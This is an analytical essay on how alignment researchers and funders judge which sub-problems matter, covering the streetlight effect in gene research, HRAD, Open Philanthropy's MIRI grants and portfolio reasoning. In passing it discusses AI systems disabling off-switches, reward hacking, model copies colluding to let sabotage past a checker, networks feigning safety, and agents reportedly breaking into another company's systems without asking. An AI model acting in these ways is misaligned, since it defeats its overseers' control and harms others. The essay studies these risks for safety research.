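Some of the fifteen features, such as how badly people tolerate mutations in the gene, also reflect its importance, so the model doesn't measure convenience alone. Scientists do favour important genes. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as others to show genetic signs of importance. However, the gap in attention between the most-studied and least-studied genes was much larger, at 13-fold. The model also predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on each gene, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding everything known about the gene's links to disease raised this only to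 0.73, and those links alone gave 0.43.

Researchers don't necessarily move to new problems when technology makes them easier to study. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. About 27% of genes had never received the equivalent of one full paper, although data that could guide an experiment already existed for 83% of these. Junior scientists had a reason to avoid the least-studied fifth of genes, since those who had worked on them were less likely to go on to lead their own research. Even the grants meant for exploratory work showed the same imbalance.

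Scientists neglect little-studied genes even when their experiments measure thousands of genes at once and so don't depend on anybody's favourite gene. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) found that these genes do turn up in the results, but that scientists drop them when they summarise and write up the work. Urgency didn't seem to help much either. Early in the pandemic, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) found that scientists were passing over human genes that large surveys had linked to the disease, unless the genes were already popular. At that point it was too early to tell how important those genes were, or whether someone had already begun to work on them.

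An economic model suggests why even perfectly rational researchers might crowd onto the same projects. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) imagine people choosing between projects of unknown value in two rounds. After the first round, everyone learns what the chosen projects are worth. People can share a project without reducing its value. One example has five people and five projects, and each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6, and a 20% chance of being worth 15.

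If nobody knows anything at the start, the five people try all five projects. They have a 67% chance of finding one worth 15, and each earns about 14.6 on average over the two rounds. If everyone instead knows from the start that one project is worth 6, a person who explores an unknown project, worth 3.6 on average, gives up 2.4 in the first round. She has a 20% chance of finding a project worth 15, which would earn her 9 more than the known one in the second round, so she can expect to gain 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, which is less than she gives up. Everyone therefore chooses the known project both times and earns 12, and nobody finds a project worth 15. Yet if she had explored, all five people could have expected to gain 1.8 each, or 9 in total, for a loss of only 2.4. She doesn't take the others' gains into account because she receives none of them.

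Hoelzemann and colleagues also had 180 people play this kind of game online, in groups of five, for a total of 720 rounds. The players looked for gems hidden in five mountains, each with a 20% chance of holding a diamond, the most valuable gem. When the game showed them the location of a medium-value gem at the start, the share of the other mountains that groups explored fell by 39 percentage points. In rounds with a diamond, their chance of finding it fell by 56 percentage points. Showing them a low-value gem had no clear effect. The harm from showing a medium-value gem disappeared when only the first player to choose a mountain got paid for it, since the others then had to look elsewhere.

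They found a similar pattern in the search for the genes behind diseases. In 1982 scientists linked Tangier disease, which leaves people with very little "good" cholesterol, to a gene that looked moderately promising, but they didn't find the gene that causes it until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, gave only weak leads, so scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, although a similar number of papers had been published on the two diseases. Across thousands of diseases, those whose best lead before 2000 was moderate were less likely to have a breakthrough than those with only weak leads. The difference was about 11 percentage points in the main comparison and 16 in the paper's abstract.

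An early moderate lead went with a longer delay even among diseases whose strong gene had turned up by 2019, which suggests that the pattern isn't only due to diseases that have no single strong gene to find. Hoelzemann and colleagues also looked at genes that humans share with mice, which scientists tend to study first because mouse experiments are cheap. When more of these genes happened to be moderate leads for a disease, breakthroughs were again rarer and later. The effect was weaker where many scientists were competing, though the estimates for those diseases are too uncertain to show that it disappeared. Their working paper hasn't been peer reviewed.

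If alignment research resembles this, a method that works moderately well may hold it back more than one that obviously fails. Experimenters might stay too long with RLHF because it improves chatbots, and theorists with proof-based agents because these yield theorems. The game also explains why Alice might not pass on what she learned about the difficulty of her problem. It could save the next person months, but nobody rewards her for sharing it. Players in the game know what a diamond is worth when they see one, though, while an alignment researcher may not know for decades whether a result is a diamond or a ruby. The genetic studies therefore show that a field can crowd around convenient problems, but not whether debate or decision theory is one of them.

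### When it makes sense to start with an easy problem

Starting with an easy problem makes sense if the work produces a tool for harder ones. Stoeger and colleagues found that scientists who cite large-scale studies tend to work on less familiar genes than those who cite studies of single genes. Hoelzemann and colleagues want funders to pay for more "floodlights" of this kind, broad surveys that cover a whole area instead of its most promising spot. In alignment, Gao and colleagues used one reward model in place of human judges. Their setup is something like a tool, because others can use it to study over-optimisation without human judges. Benson-Tilsen allows that some work on interpreting the internals of neural networks may be like learning to grind stone, which might one day lead to lenses and telescopes.

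People who have a new tool won't necessarily use it to look somewhere new. Hoelzemann and colleagues give the Human Genome Project as an example of a floodlight, but Stoeger and colleagues found that, with rare exceptions, the project did not lead scientists to explore new genes. So someone who justifies an easy problem by the tool it will produce also needs to say who will use the tool, and on what.

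Easy problems can also reveal where the hard part is, as the three-step shutdown problem did when Soares and colleagues tried to make the agent indifferent to its button. The attempt made it clear that designers need to do more than choose the right payoff. They also need the agent to pass its obedience on to whatever it builds, which was less obvious beforehand. An easier version of a problem is much less useful if it leaves out the difficulty altogether, as Carol's would if she assumed that nobody can tamper with the sensors.

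Many researchers claim less than this for their work. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's article had often heard people say, after discussing why their approach couldn't solve alignment, that it might still be a useful part of a larger solution. The participant replied that even this is demanding, because someone who makes a part for a machine has to know something about the other parts, and most of these researchers hadn't tried to work out what the rest of the solution would look like.

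Another reviewer of the article thought that people shouldn't always reason backwards from the problem this way, and that researchers with well-developed curiosity and taste can do great alignment work without trying to solve alignment directly. That may be true of the best researchers, but everyone else can claim to have the same curiosity and taste, and neither they nor their funders can easily tell who is right.

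Even Benson-Tilsen agrees that a large group doing early-stage science can reasonably work on whatever problems are tractable. He thinks the alignment field of 2024 would eventually have solved the real problems this way, moving from one tractable problem to the next. He objects that this would take a very long time, because alignment requires ideas about minds that nobody has had yet, and that AGI may arrive first.

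## How can one test whether a sub-problem bears on safe AGI?

If AGI may arrive before researchers have worked through every problem they can make progress on, they need a way to tell in advance which problems matter. People on both sides have proposed or used rules of thumb for this. Six are useful, though each sometimes gives the wrong answer. The clearest examples of wrong answers come from other fields, because nobody has built an AGI and so nobody knows for certain which problems bear on it.

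### Work backwards from a safe AGI

A commenter under Issa Rice's 2020 post proposed working backwards from the finished AGI. Mainstream AI researchers will have completed some research anyway, and the missing research is the smallest addition that would let them create an aligned AGI. The commenter thought a safety researcher should look for questions that are likely to be part of this missing research, that people can already state, and that they have some way to start on. Among the best candidates, the commenter preferred those whose answers would help with the rest of the missing research and wouldn't bring AGI much closer.

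A company that wants to sell household robots will certainly work out how to make them walk and understand speech, because customers won't buy a robot that can't. That research belongs to $R_1$, and a safety researcher can leave it alone, even though no robot would work without it. The company has less reason to find out whether a robot would still obey if it could get away with disobeying, since customers can't see the difference in the shop. If nobody can align a robot without knowing this, the question belongs to $R_2$.

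The boundary moves over time. An essay from OpenAI calls alignment "the core problem in AI research", so companies may now be doing some work that MIRI could expect nobody else to do in 2014. The order of the work also matters. According to *A note about differential technological development*, alignment work that requires a theoretical understanding of minds seems to need serial time, meaning that people can't speed it up much by working in parallel. A large team can divide up the work of examining a trained network, but not the work of developing a theory in which each idea depends on the one before. If both jobs are in $R_2$, people should start with the theory.

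Someone who looked only for the smallest addition that would make a car safe would wrongly reject seat belts, since a car with perfect brakes and a perfect driver is fairly safe without them. People want seat belts because they can't count on either. Researchers may also want two ways to catch a deceptive AI, even though one would be enough if it worked. If each has an independent 60% chance of working, there is an 84% chance that at least one works.

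People can also work backwards from a mistaken idea of what AGI will be like. In 2018, a researcher who expected AGI to develop in a simulated world like DeepMind's Gaia might have included in $R_2$ a theory of how simulated predators learn to cooperate. The success of language models has made that theory look much less necessary.

A list of problems is more convincing if it comes from an attempt to solve the whole problem. *Nate Soares is answering questions about MIRI at the EA Forum* describes how MIRI found many of its open problems by asking how to build an aligned superintelligence. It compares this with how Johannes Kepler got rid of epicycles, the circles upon circles that earlier astronomers used to explain planetary motion. Kepler was "up to his elbows in epicycle data", unlike armchair philosophers. But he had years of measurements of real planets, whereas MIRI had no superintelligence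 to measure.

### The demand for a list of tasks

In 2010 a critic of the Singularity Institute asked for something stricter, called *taskification*. The Institute's supporters thought that research on decision theory could lead to a friendly AI, and the critic wanted them to list the tasks in between, in enough detail for others to judge whether each was feasible.

Without such a list, the critic could tell a similar story about solid-state physics. Research on solids might produce cheap new technologies, which would meet people's needs and calm political unrest. Armed forces in stable countries might then take more care with AI, and this might delay an unfriendly AI until someone had a better idea. Every step is possible, so the mere possibility of a path from decision theory to a friendly AI is no reason to prefer decision theory to physics.

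One reply is that early science can't supply such a list. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he didn't know of any element that could sustain one. He couldn't have listed the tasks that led to the atomic bomb twelve years later, and a critic who insisted on the list would have told him to stop. A detailed list also doesn't guarantee relevance, since people can write one for a machine that nobody will ever build.

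In a later discussion, a trained project manager argued that MIRI should plan backwards from its goal. The people who built the first atomic bombs knew that a bomb had to fit in an aeroplane and be ready before the war was over. These requirements led them to uranium-235 and plutonium, whereas a general programme of nuclear physics might have spent years on thorium, which is more plentiful. The project manager thought that, similarly, only a small fraction of possible theories of friendly AI would lead to a machine that a careful team could finish before a less careful one did.

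Yudkowsky apparently replied that MIRI worked on the most promising problems it could see at each point, and wouldn't build anything it didn't yet know how to make safe. At the time this meant studying agents with unlimited computing power, because no problem about agents with limited power seemed more relevant.

This is a sensible way to begin, but someone can go on choosing promising problems forever. A researcher who can't list every task can at least describe the next one and say what would make her give up. Szilard could have done both. His next task was to find an element that releases more than one neutron for each one it absorbs, and he would have had to give up his idea if no element did.

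The 2010 critic also predicted that if someone did break the research into clear tasks, academics would become interested and solve them on their own. In the terms of the 2020 comment, the tasks would move from $R_2$ to $R_1$. A small organisation might then achieve more by listing the tasks than by working on them.

### Make the problem easier and see what is left

In 2015 Soares explained that MIRI chose its open problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". For example, if designers had unlimited computing power and wanted only a machine that makes as much diamond as possible, they would still have to define diamond in terms of the machine's world-model. Neither faster computers nor a better account of human values would solve that problem.

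Soares said that mathematicians and computer scientists often put the same question slightly differently, by asking whether a problem reduces to a simpler one. MIRI could ask this about building a beneficial AI. If someone solves that problem assuming unlimited computing power, what remains is to get a similar result from a real computer. How much this helps depends on how much work remains. In this sense AIXI reduces building an AGI to approximating AIXI, but that approximation is nearly all of the work.

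One commenter thought MIRI was making the problem unnecessarily difficult and proposed starting with perhaps 100 childlike AGIs, testing their safety, and then copying and improving the safest designs as the population became larger and more intelligent. This might reveal faults that a simplified model leaves out, but the developers would have to trust that a design that is safe in a childlike AGI will stay safe in a much cleverer one.

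A simplified version of a problem can leave out the danger. An engineer who models a bridge as perfectly rigid can't study whether it will twist in the wind, as the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did before it collapsed in 1940.

It can also make a problem look more important than it is. No program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. This *halting problem* remains unsolvable on any ordinary computer, no matter how fast it is or how much memory it has. But engineers who need reliable aircraft software don't have to solve it, because they write programs that are simple enough to check.

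### Name the failure that a solution would prevent

Another reasonable test is to describe an accident and show how solving the sub-problem would prevent it. Dewey used this test when he asked Soares for a failure that some HRAD topic would address. The shutdown problem does well, since a solution would remove an AI's reason to disable its off-switch. Logical uncertainty does badly, because Soares said MIRI had no single failure in mind when it chose the topic.

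The failure can be a stalled project rather than a catastrophe. In his comments on *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Soares thought a careful AGI team might well see that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in any reasonable time. The system may hurt nobody while it stays in the laboratory, but a less careful team could overtake the careful one. Research that helped the careful team fix its system would therefore bear on safety, even if nobody could point to an accident it had prevented.

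This rule rejects useful general tools. People who improved microscopes in the eighteenth century couldn't have named an epidemic that their lenses would prevent, but doctors later needed microscopes to find the bacteria that cause cholera and tuberculosis. The rule also accepts work on failures that sound frightening but that engineers already know how to prevent. For example, a cosmic ray might flip a bit in an AGI's memory and reverse its goal. That accident is very specific, but computers have had error-correcting memory for decades, so a new theory of cosmic rays and AGI would add almost nothing.

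### Change the machine

Some problems exist only for one kind of machine. Researchers can check for this by changing the agent's design or limiting its computing power, and seeing whether the problem remains.

The result of such a test can depend on how broadly one describes the sub-problem. The Löbian obstacle stops an agent that acts only on proofs, but not developers who approve a successor based on tests. Both still face the broader question of when to trust a more capable successor.

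Paul Christiano made a comparison of this kind in the discussion under Dewey's article, when someone suggested that his approach looked promising only because few people had criticised it. He replied that MIRI would face several of the same problems. He said that logical inductors can be unreliable in much the same ways as machine-learning systems, and that both approaches have to break thinking down into smaller steps and will eventually need a definition of what people would want after long reflection. If he was right, these problems are worth working on because they matter whichever approach people choose.

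However, two approaches can face the same problem and need different solutions. A participant imagined that MIRI's research ends with the advice to search, or approximately search, through all possible actions for the one that scores highest on your utility function. A person breaking a task into steps for Christiano's system couldn't follow this advice, because people don't have a utility function to consult.

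This rule fails when nearly everyone uses the machine that has the problem. A researcher in 1975 might have dismissed C's trouble with strings as a quirk of one language, but programmers went on to write much of the world's software in C. Conversely, a limit can apply to every machine without making an AGI dangerous. For example, no machine can know every digit of π.

### Look for contact with present systems

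Dewey argued that if HRAD were likely to apply to advanced AI, some of its early results should already apply to current systems, especially if advanced AI will be similar to them. He hadn't found any that did. Two very accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him, however, that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration for their work. He thought logical uncertainty might also inspire such work, but considered such inspiration a much weaker case for HRAD than the one MIRI was making.

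Another test is to ask people who know present systems well. Dewey's organisation, Open Philanthropy, had seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers review five of MIRI's HRAD papers. Some reviewers found parts of the work novel and impressive. But based on the reviews overall, HRAD seemed to Open Philanthropy to have little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical research.

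Dewey knew that experts can overlook good work. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a very significant advance in philosophical decision theory, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. He had heard from a small number of philosophers who had studied that work seriously and thought well of it, but he had no similar evidence from AI researchers about HRAD.

In 2015 this rule would have counted against the shutdown problem. The best-known neural networks of the time recognised pictures and played video games, and none could have found its own off-switch. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents could break into another company's systems from inside a test. The rule no longer counted against the problem, because AI had become more capable rather than because the theory had improved.

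The rule also works badly if AGI doesn't look much like today's AI, a possibility that accounted for much of Dewey's remaining confidence in HRAD. One participant in the discussion hoped HRAD would help people push mainstream research away from designs that nobody can understand, in which case the theory wouldn't need to describe the neural networks it was meant to replace.

Being able to study a problem in real systems doesn't make it important for AGI safety. For example, language models used to miscount the letters in ordinary words. Researchers could study this fault in real models, but it had little to do with whether an AGI would be safe.

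### Ask what a developer would do differently

Another test is to imagine that a problem has been solved and ask what a developer would change the next day. After seeing Gao and colleagues' curves, a developer may stop optimising against a reward model sooner. It is harder to think of anything she would change after learning that two FairBots cooperate.

In the discussion under *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, Vanessa Kosoy, who has her own programme of theoretical research, described three goals for theory that would each give developers something to use:

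- *A practical algorithm with a guarantee.* Researchers define alignment mathematically and prove that a usable algorithm satisfies the definition, or at least have evidence as solid as the evidence behind modern cryptography.
- *An impractical algorithm with a guarantee.* Researchers prove that a slow algorithm is aligned, then use experiments and informal arguments to show that a practical one is probably as good.
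- *A precise account of what can go wrong.* Researchers describe every possible kind of failure rigorously, which gives developers informal reasons to think that their algorithm avoids them.

Kosoy illustrated the impractical algorithm with Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how good each action is. Mathematicians have proved that the basic version eventually learns the right values. Engineers designed a version with a deep neural network by analogy with the basic one, and it works in practice, although Kosoy knew of no such proof for it.

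Rohin Shah was more optimistic about Kosoy's three plans than about HRAD, because the plans are directly about the AI system that people will eventually build, while HRAD would help only indirectly. He made an exception for clearing up the confusion behind the remark that people could just unplug an AGI, because that work is directly about AGI safety and he thought it important.

Kosoy saw closer links between HRAD and her own work. For example, an AI that learns from its user has to translate the user's knowledge into terms that make sense from its own position in the world, and she thought this would require a theory of counterfactuals.

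People other than developers can also act on a result. Suppose someone proves that no affordable test can distinguish a safe network from one that is pretending to be safe. A company in a race might carry on as before, but a government might block the network's release. The rule can also be too generous. Developers would quickly adopt a cheap way to make chatbots more polite, but this would do nothing to stop an AGI from taking over.

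### Five problems compared

The table applies the six rules to four of the older puzzles and to *reward hacking*, in which a trained model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. An AI faces a Newcomb-like choice when its copies will probably choose as it does, or when someone can predict what it will do. "Yes" means that the rule favours working on the problem. A dagger (†) marks a verdict that relies on a result or argument from a named researcher, and the others are the author's own judgement.

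| Problem | Work backwards | Simplify | Name the failure | Change the machine | Present systems | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation by proof | unclear | no longer † | yes | partly † | partly † | no |
| Logical uncertainty | unclear | partly | no † | yes † | partly † | no |
| Shutdown problem | yes | yes † | yes † | partly | partly | yes |
| Newcomb-like choices | unclear | yes | yes † | yes | yes † | partly |
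| Reward hacking | partly | partly | yes † | yes † | yes † | yes † |

Cooperation by proof has become less attractive as a puzzle because Barasz and colleagues solved the simple version. The solution still works with limited computing power, but it requires programs whose behaviour other programs can prove things about, and neural networks aren't like that. The relevant failure is easy to name: two AIs might fight even though both would gain from cooperating.

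Whether logical uncertainty remains a problem after simplifying depends on how much computing power the designers are given. A reasoner that could finish any calculation instantly would have no reason to be unsure about a digit of π, but one with enormous but finite computing power would still be unsure of some facts. Applying MIRI's question carelessly would therefore exclude one of its own main topics. The topic's connection to present systems is also limited, because Christiano claimed only that logical inductors and trained networks have similar faults, not that the theory had helped anyone repair a network.

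The shutdown problem does best of the older puzzles. Companies must already be able to stop the agents they sell, but they have much less commercial reason to learn how to stop an agent that could outwit them, so that part of the problem is probably in $R_2$. A developer can use the existing theorems only to rule out designs, but with a solution she would know what to build.

Newcomb-like choices could affect how companies supervise their AIs, though they may seem the least practical of the five. A company might use one copy of a model to check another copy's work. If the checker predicts that the other copy will reason as it does, the two could let each other's sabotage through without exchanging a message. A developer who knew this was likely would use a different model as the checker. But she would need to know how the models actually choose, and she might not learn that even if philosophers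 settled which decision theory is correct.

Reward hacking is rated only "partly" for working backwards because companies will try to fix the hacks that annoy their customers but may never look for hacks that nobody notices. Simplification also gives a mixed result. If developers had a perfect measure of what they wanted, models could not do well by exploiting its errors. But a powerful agent might still seize control of the reward signal, and that problem remains even with unlimited computing power.

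### Where the tests conflict

Adding up the verdicts in each row would be misleading because the rules overlap. If a problem shows up in present systems, a developer can usually do something about it, so adding both verdicts counts much of the same evidence twice. The disagreements between the rules are more informative.

Simplifying tends to favour the older puzzles, while looking at present systems tends to favour faults in today's models. Much of the dispute about HRAD follows this division. *Goalpost for usefulness of HRAD work* points out that advocates count a better understanding as progress, whereas critics ask whether the theory has been useful in AI so far. HRAD can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other, so the two sides can disagree without either being wrong about the facts.

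Which standard deserves more weight depends on the failure someone is worried about. The leading companies all train neural networks, so a theory of how an AGI learns should be testable on a network now. For a theory about what an AI would do once it could defeat its developers, a simplified model may be the best thing available.

Looking at present systems conflicts with working backwards in a less obvious way. The more trouble a fault causes today's customers, the more likely companies are to fix it, and the less likely it is to be in $R_2$. A researcher who studies reward hacking can deal with this by asking which hacks would remain once every customer was satisfied. Those are the hacks that users and their tests can't detect, and they are harder to study than the ones customers complain about.

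Almost any machine will have to deal with logical uncertainty, so the problem remains when designs change, but the same generality makes it hard to tie the problem to a particular failure. Rice and Manheim note that a plan for making AI safer is weaker when it relies on more assumptions. For work on logical uncertainty to help, someone has to find a good theory, the theory has to describe how a real system reasons, and developers have to be able to use that description to check the system's goals. A researcher can defend this work, but she should say which of these steps she is least sure of.

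Ngo's history gives a reason to distrust some of these tests. Ngo argues that the future could go in so many ways that people can easily find a scenario in which their own work makes a difference, especially when money or a strong wish to matter encourages them to look for one. Working backwards, naming a failure and imagining a developer's choices all require such a scenario. Simplifying a problem or changing the machine leaves less room for this bias, because another mathematician can check whether the problem remains.

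Researchers could make it harder to fool themselves by writing down, before they start, the scenario and what would make them abandon the problem. Someone who works on cooperation by proof, for example, might write that companies will soon let their AIs make agreements through short programs, and that she will choose another problem if no company has tried this within three years.

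## How should effort be divided while relevance is uncertain?

Funders can't wait until every test of relevance gives the same result. In 2016 Open Philanthropy decided how much to give MIRI and published its reasons. Its staff considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, but settled on a grant of $500,000.

### Open Philanthropy's review

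For Open Philanthropy's review, MIRI picked five papers and results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with how a system can reason about computations like its own, so the review didn't cover the shutdown problem or Newcomb-like choices. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour the work of newer staff because it wanted to know what one more researcher would add.

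Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks. Two of them and one or two outside academics read each of the four written works. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI hadn't written it up yet and wanted it kept confidential.

Reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the clear exception of a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on proof-checking software. The advisers compared the total output with what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. They generally didn't think solving the problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda would be crucial for safety, and they agreed strongly that solutions would be especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative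 AI within 20 years.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked the time for a long exchange with its staff. If that explanation is right, the poor reviews are only weak evidence against the work. Suppose good work of this kind gets a lukewarm review 70% of the time and poor work gets one 90% of the time. A lukewarm review should then lower a reader's confidence that the work is good from 50% to only about 44%. But any organisation could make the same prediction about weak work, so a funder still needs to find a reviewer who understands the work and has no stake in it.

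Open Philanthropy gave MIRI some money anyway, partly because it didn't fully trust its own verdict. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. MIRI had also written in depth about aligning AI with human values as early as 2001, when very few others paid attention. Open Philanthropy thought any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible.

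A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget for each year. It explained that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, the result that no outside academic had seen in 2016. It remained sceptical overall, but was now much more confident that MIRI's research had at least "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One enthusiastic review is weak evidence for multiplying a yearly grant by two and a half, and Open Philanthropy admitted that it wouldn't usually do this for a review alone. It was also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI, since it had by then made several other grants in the field.

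### Dewey's estimate

In 2017, Dewey explained his doubts about HRAD and estimated its chance of helping. If it reached a high level of maturity while people did relatively little other alignment research, he thought it had about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI around the time advanced AI became possible. Once he took other research into account, his estimate fell to about 10%.

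The fall came mainly from a rival approach that he called learning to reason from humans. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so it could reach a very harmful decision only through steps that people would endorse. He also hoped that such a system would recognise unfamiliar situations, act more cautiously in them, and check with a person. He was about 75% confident that research of this general kind was more promising than HRAD.

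Both of Dewey's figures assume that HRAD matures, so estimating the chance that a grant will pay off means multiplying by the chance that researchers get that far. Even so, he didn't treat 10% as negligible. MIRI's staff had thought carefully about AI risk for years, and he believed it would be a mistake to give only a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was.

Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants at that stage to come from *field-building*, which here means increasing the number of people who understand both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. HRAD did little for this, because few AI researchers found it attractive. But for the same reason, other people and funders would probably neglect it, so money for HRAD was more likely to pay for work that wouldn't happen otherwise. Dewey wanted enough HRAD research to continue for people to find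 out whether it was more important than it looked. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

Wei Dai thought it was too early to prefer the rival approach. Christiano had developed the best-known version almost alone, and it had received perhaps a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's work, so its worst faults might not have come up yet. For example, if a human overseer forbids an AI to use a dangerous technique, it isn't obvious how that AI will keep up with one whose owner allows it.

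Wei Dai also pointed out that all four of Open Philanthropy's advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Two worked at OpenAI, which had also received a grant, and Open Philanthropy didn't seem to have consulted people with MIRI's outlook about OpenAI's grant. Someone replied that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had begun with MIRI's approach and moved away from it. Wei Dai answered by listing other people who knew MIRI's work well.

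Christiano argued that his approach was more concrete than MIRI's, since he was already writing code for it, and therefore easier to criticise. He also thought people should work on the difficulties the two approaches share before turning to decision theory or logical uncertainty. A funder can follow this advice without first deciding which side is right.

### What has happened to Dewey's premises

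Much of Dewey's remaining hope for HRAD came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look like the machine learning of 2017. That is less likely now that the most capable systems are neural networks, so his estimate should fall unless HRAD can help with neural networks too, as Ngo now hopes agent foundations will.

Dewey's optimism about learning from humans has proved partly justified. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But it warns that this improvement hasn't kept pace with the higher stakes, and that models still can't reliably resist people who try to make them misbehave. RLHF also differs somewhat from the method Dewey had in mind, because it mainly rewards answers that people like, while he wanted people to approve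 of the reasoning as well.

His hope that AI systems would check with people before doing something drastic looks less plausible now, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without asking.

That incident fits Dewey's prediction of early warnings, but it is less clear that such warnings would lead researchers to a missing theory. Researchers don't need a theory of logical uncertainty to see that agents shouldn't attack another company, and it is hard to say which failure would have shown that the theory was missing. His most important premise, that learning from humans would still work for a system its developers could no longer correct, remains untested.

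### The value of one more researcher

One reader of Dewey's assessment wrote that if a topic had a 10% chance of being instrumental in humanity's survival, the right number of people to work on it would be "as many as are available". This overlooks what those people would do instead. A funder needs to compare the *marginal value* of different lines of research, which is the good that one more researcher would do in each. A rough formula is

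$$V = p \times s \times u \times B$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the problem bears on safe AGI, $s$ is how much one more researcher adds to the chance of solving it, $u$ is the chance that nobody else would solve it in time, and $B$ is the benefit if all goes well.

Suppose a funder can pay for one more person to work either on flaws in chatbots' reward models or on a theory of when to trust a more capable successor. The numbers below are invented, and the benefit is in arbitrary units.

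| Line of research | $p$ | $s$ | $u$ | $B$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in reward models | 60% | 2% | 10% | 100 | 0.12 |
| Trust in successors | 10% | 2% | 80% | 100 | 0.16 |

The next researcher should work on the theory, even though it is only one-sixth as likely to matter, because companies will probably fix the reward models anyway. After a few people have joined, the easiest ideas will be gone. If another person would then add only 1% to the chance of a solution, the value of adding them falls to 0.08, and the next researcher should work on reward models instead.

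The formula works only if we estimate each probability assuming that the earlier conditions hold. So $u$ is the probability that others will neglect the theory *if it turns out to matter*. As AI systems begin to build their own successors, signs that the theory matters may draw other people to it without the funder's help. If that lowers $u$ from 80% to 30%, the value drops to 0.06, half that of the work on reward models. Someone who estimates neglect by counting the people who work on a topic today can easily overrate unpopular research.

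Some donors have tried to estimate replaceability paper by paper. *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity* assessed whether AI researchers who weren't concerned about safety would probably have written each paper anyway. That is easier to judge for a theorem about self-trusting agents than for a method that makes a chatbot more reliable, and it doesn't establish whether the paper was worth writing.

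What a grant takes away from other work depends on whether money or people are scarcer. Another reader of Dewey's assessment thought that Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy helped give away, had so much money and so few good opportunities in AI safety that it should pursue every decent one. In that case, the main loss is the work the researchers would otherwise have done. Open Philanthropy had considered this in 2016 and guessed that MIRI mostly didn't draw people away from places where they would do more good, such as the top AI companies.

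Funding research can also do harm, which an estimate that includes only the chance of helping would miss. If Wei Dai is right that MIRI still planned to build an AGI in 2016, a larger grant would have helped to pay for that. Someone replied in the discussion of Ngo's retrospective that MIRI's work hadn't made the world's situation much worse, whereas some writers thought Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI had.

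### The case for a portfolio

Estimates like Dewey's are so uncertain that a funder may not want to rely on any one of them. Viktoriya Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that different teams should work from different assumptions, so that at least some are likely to be right. She considered a line of research worthwhile if it covers reasonable assumptions that nobody else is exploring. Her main example was MIRI, whose research she called "somewhat controversial" but considered quite useful to the field as a whole because its combination of assumptions was unique.

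Her most important question was how similar future AI will be to present systems. People who expect a close resemblance tend to run experiments, while those who don't tend to reason from first principles. She pointed out that researchers had neglected the possibility of a partial resemblance. They had also mostly neglected systems made of many separately trained parts, which could check and limit one another. Almost all the agent puzzles concern a single unified agent, so a field that funded both theory and experiments could still overlook these systems.

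Krakovna also saw a use for combining methods on one problem. Designers could write down a few obvious, stable preferences, such as breathable air, and let a system learn vaguer ideas like harm from people. If the system failed to learn that air pollution is harmful, the written preference for breathable air might still make up for the mistake.

Unlikely assumptions about AGI deserve more attention as the field grows, because each researcher added to the likelier ones helps less than the last. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AGI will resemble today's systems and a 20% chance that it won't, and that each case needs its own safety research. Each researcher has an independent 10% chance of solving the problem they work on. With ten researchers, the best plan is to put all of them on the likelier case, which gives a 52% chance of having the solution that AGI turns out to need. Moving one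 of them to the other case lowers this to 51%. With thirty researchers, putting everyone on the likelier case gives 77%, but a split of 22 and 8 gives about 84%.

The calculation assumes that people can make progress alone. If a theory needs eight people who talk every week, a funder who pays for only two wastes the money. The calculation also assumes that each possibility needs only one solution. If a safe AGI needs several results at once, developers can't build it when only one project in the portfolio succeeds.

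Krakovna's argument covers only *reasonable* assumptions and provides no way to recognise them. A theory with implausible assumptions can also combine them in a unique way, so someone still has to judge which possibilities are likely enough to include. MIRI and its critics disagree about that judgement. Krakovna liked the idea of filtering proposals for quality and then choosing among them by lottery. A lottery would reduce the influence of reviewers' tastes, but filtering still requires reviewers who can tell good work from bad, and Open Philanthropy had trouble finding them in 2016.

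### Who pays for theory now

MIRI has done much less alignment research since 2024, so the field can no longer count on it to sustain theoretical work. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. Most of the 21 research areas it listed concerned experiments on neural networks, though one was the theory of what such networks tend to learn. In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million and welcomed proposals from fields such as computational complexity, game theory and learning theory.

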